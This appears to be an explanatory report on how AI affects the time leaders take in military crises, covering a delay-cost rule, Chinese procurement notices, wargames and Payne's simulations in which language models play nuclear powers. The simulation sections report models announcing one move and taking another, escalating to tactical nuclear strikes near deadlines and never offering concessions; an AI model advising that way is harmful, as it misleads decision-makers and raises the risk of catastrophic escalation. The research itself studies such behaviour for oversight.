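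How long a leader should wait for a check depends heavily on the stakes. If a mistake would do 10,000 units of harm, as a nuclear war might on this scale, then cutting its chance from 10 to 9.9 percent is worth 10 units, or five hours of delay. If the order is easy to reverse and a mistake would do only 20 units of harm, the original check is worth 1.4 units, and the leader should wait no more than 42 minutes for it. So moving ships closer to Taiwan can be a quick decision, while firing on Chinese ships should take longer. Kennedy's blockade likewise left him free to order an air strike later, but he could not have taken back an air strike.

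The harm from delay is rarely the same each hour. Waiting may do almost no harm until a Chinese landing force sails, and then a great deal within minutes. In that case, a leader should use every check that will finish before the force sails and start the slowest ones first.

In this rule, p₀ and p₁ should include both the chance that the president acts on a false alarm and the chance that the president dismisses a real attack as one. A check has no value if no possible result would change the order, even if it would reassure people.

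Nobody knows the true values in a crisis, and an official who wants to strike can easily justify it by assigning a high value to the harm from delay. The rule is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. If the Pentagon rates the harm from each hour of delay at 10 and the State Department rates it at 1, the deputies should be debating what China can do in the next few hours, a question intelligence officers may be able to help answer.

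### Fear of a faster rival

A rival's AI can make each hour of delay seem more harmful. If the president in the invented example believes that Chinese software has doubled the hourly harm from 2 to 4, the total harm from the three-hour check appears to be 12, and the check seems not worth doing. If the hourly harm is still 2, the president who skips the check has acted too soon because of a mistaken belief.

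Such beliefs are hard to correct. In the 1950s, American officials feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, both of which were mythical, according to AI Frontiers. Analysts can at least count bombers and missiles in photographs, but a satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show how well its software plans a war.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time to reason about nuclear weapons may adopt "launch on warning", which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or give commanders advance permission to fire. Speed also makes people more likely to rely on snap judgments.

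*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also gives reasons to expect more caution. Armed forces test their systems because they want them to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The article predicts that countries will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. A president who can "ride out" an attack has less reason to fear an opponent that acts quickly.

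Some deadlines are getting shorter. AI Frontiers describes boost-glide weapons, missiles that AI-enabled navigation helps steer around sensors and defenses. Defenders detect them later than ordinary ballistic missiles, which could leave less than ten minutes to decide instead of roughly 15 to 30. The president would then be right to think there was little time, and the best response may be to settle as much as possible in advance.

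In a conventional crisis, a rival with fast targeting software may still take time to decide. Chinese officials also have to check reports, consult one another and get the attention of Xi Jinping, who is very busy. According to AI Frontiers, China's rules reserve the authority to launch nuclear weapons for Xi as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and the country's leaders want AI to give Beijing closer control over military operations. In late 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A president who assumes that China will decide as fast as its targeting software works may give up hours that could have been used to deliberate.

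### What China is trying to buy

The Chinese military's purchasing notices provide some evidence of what it wants from AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public requests that the military issued in 2023 and 2024. Many concerned sensors, targeting or surveillance, but some were for systems to support strategic decisions.

These systems would collect news, social media and business data and use them to forecast unrest and political tensions. One request was for software that could predict "the future direction" of certain kinds of events. Another was for tools to help commanders plan a response to major events at home or abroad. China's military has an extra reason to want such tools, because it doubts its officers' skill at making decisions.

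Probasco and colleagues conclude that the United States may have to rethink how it signals to China. Suppose Washington moves an aircraft carrier away from Taiwan to show restraint and explains this privately to Beijing. A Chinese AI system that relies mainly on public sources would pick up the ship's movement but not the explanation, and it might give more weight to an angry speech in Congress. Chinese officials would then have to reconcile the system's assessment with their diplomats' reports, which could take hours, though they might skip that step and trust the system.

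The notices are good evidence of ambition but weak evidence that the systems were used. Most had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The notices exclude secret purchases and do not show which systems worked or whether any reached China's leaders.

### Did a person or a machine choose this?

If a Chinese drone fires on an American ship, the president will want to know whether Beijing ordered it. If the drone uses AI, officials also have to consider whether software chose the target, whether a person approved the choice, and whether the software worked as intended. The answers may be in Chinese computer logs that American officials can't see.

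Learning that a machine made a mistake may not calm anyone down. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, reported two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought retaliation for an accident that killed American troops was more justified when the accident involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators.

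Taking more time may not always lead to restraint. Kennedy's advisers used their time to find reasons against an attack, but officials who spend three hours establishing that an AI weapon misfired may become more eager to retaliate. Retaliating could be rational, because punishing a careless deployment might discourage another. But if both governments reason this way, an AI error could start a conflict in circumstances where a human error would not have.

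Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence for the American side than when people had. The experts were less forgiving, however, when a rival's weapon used AI. They were responding to hypothetical cases before chatbots became common, and they may feel differently now that many of them use AI every day.

People also seem to slow down when AI has real authority. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) describes two large simulations in which the researcher Whyte gave military and policy professionals no AI, an AI that supported their decisions, or an AI that could decide for itself. When AI was in charge, the professionals hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without it. By the rule above, their hesitation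 was worthwhile only if the extra intelligence could arrive in time and change the decision.

### When the rival's AI is a mystery

In early 2023, CSIS ran a crisis game to test whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, advised the fictional Green State. Its ally was in a dispute at sea with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS gave a randomly chosen group of players an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and told the others that the capabilities were unknown. It scripted Purple to escalate in each of the three rounds, whatever the players did.

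In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. Players who knew about Purple's AI and those who didn't showed no significant difference in how forceful their choices were overall, and most players combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. But players who knew about the AI chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Those who didn't know chose medium-strength responses more often, 60 percent of the time against 36 percent, partly to probe what Purple could do.

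The players without an estimate also wanted more diplomatic contact and were willing to slow operations to make time for it. At this stage, then, not knowing about Purple's AI gave them a reason to take longer.

By the third round, Purple had struck bases in both countries along with Green's early-warning radars. Players who knew about Purple's AI answered with limited strikes, while those who didn't chose a significantly stronger conventional response, hoping to shock Purple into stopping. The groups still did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

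With only 29 players, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect, so finding no significant difference in the first round is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. They also did not measure how long anyone took. But the third-round result suggests that intelligence about a rival's AI is worth collecting before a crisis, when an extra week of research does little harm.

### AI models near a deadline

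An AI adviser's recommendations may depend on its estimate of how much time is left. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

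The models' results differed sharply between the nine games with no explicit deadline and the twelve with one. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 125 meant nuclear signaling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with a deadline. Claude's median peak score stayed around 850 in both conditions.

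In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched several tactical nuclear strikes just before the deadline and described them as "controlled". Gemini had predicted only a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 usually did less than it threatened.

The models' choices changed in the games with deadlines, but Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. He built the deadlines into particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, and did not run the same story with and without a deadline. Some of the change may therefore come from the higher stakes. The win rates are also based on very few games.

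The deadline was also set as a number of turns, so the experiment tested what models do when a loss is about to become final, not whether they reason worse with less time to think. A losing player has a reason to gamble on the last turn, and the scoring counted territory but not deaths.

Accidents caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war. Both involved GPT-5.2, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model intended, and accidents never made one less severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Payne's design and interpretation of this rule. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all the games were in English and raises the question of whether the cultural associations of other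 languages could make models more restrained.

Regardless of the deadlines, no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. An adviser that never suggests concessions would have served Kennedy poorly in October 1962, when he ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Staff can test fairly quickly whether a deadline makes an AI adviser more aggressive. They could ask for options on the blockade three times, with no deadline, a two-day deadline and a two-hour deadline, changing nothing else. If the advice becomes much more aggressive, they should ask what has changed besides the wording. Some change would be reasonable, because a two-hour deadline rules out slow options such as sanctions.

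### Models and experts in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford comparison of AI models with human experts, involved far more people but did not test deadlines. In the October 2024 version of the study, 214 experts played in 48 teams, advising the US president on a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game.

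GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The newer models were less like the experts on this measure, but that does not necessarily make their advice worse. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon select targets automatically. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models can be more aggressive than people, though GPT-4 was the more cautious side in the George Mason wargame.

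The models' simulated discussions between team members were of poor quality and kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the players did. Extra time spent on a simulated debate like this would have added words but not the disagreement that changed minds in 1962. Current models can probably simulate disagreement much better, but an official should read such a debate before counting it as deliberation.

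In this game, the teams of human experts changed their choices according to whether China seemed to want escalation or the status quo. The AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training had no detectable effect on those choices.

### Do such games say anything about real leaders?

AI Frontiers argues that games like Payne's depend on an unlikely premise: that a leader has handed the nuclear decision to a machine or would ask one for advice about it. Any politician who proposed handing over the decision would face a public outcry. Payne does not claim that anyone plans to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial.

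The criticism is strong against headlines about AI starting a nuclear war. It is weaker against the idea that a leader might ask AI for advice, since President Trump reportedly asked Grok about Venezuela weeks before he ordered a raid there, though that was a much smaller decision than a nuclear strike. Even if the president never consults a model, staff who use one to draft options could pass on its tendencies. A tendency to become more aggressive near a deadline would be especially harmful, because people would have little time left to notice it.

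Still, the games reveal how certain models behave under certain rules, and the models of late 2026 may behave quite differently.

### Buying time

Governments can also make waiting less risky. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took much of a day to reach Washington in full. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. Such a link lets a president ask the other side whether an attack was deliberate while the military prepares a response, although the other side may lie.

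*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about military systems that use machine learning. If Washington and Beijing had already agreed whom to call after a drone misfired and what records to provide, an explanation might arrive in an hour instead of a day. But neither side would reveal much about its best systems, and each might still suspect the other of blaming software for a deliberate attack.

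Trying to slow the rival down by force is more dangerous. Some players in the CSIS game considered attacking the systems that supported Purple's decisions, to give people on both sides a chance to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old information and giving worse advice. Purple's leaders might then have had more time but a less accurate idea of what Green was doing.
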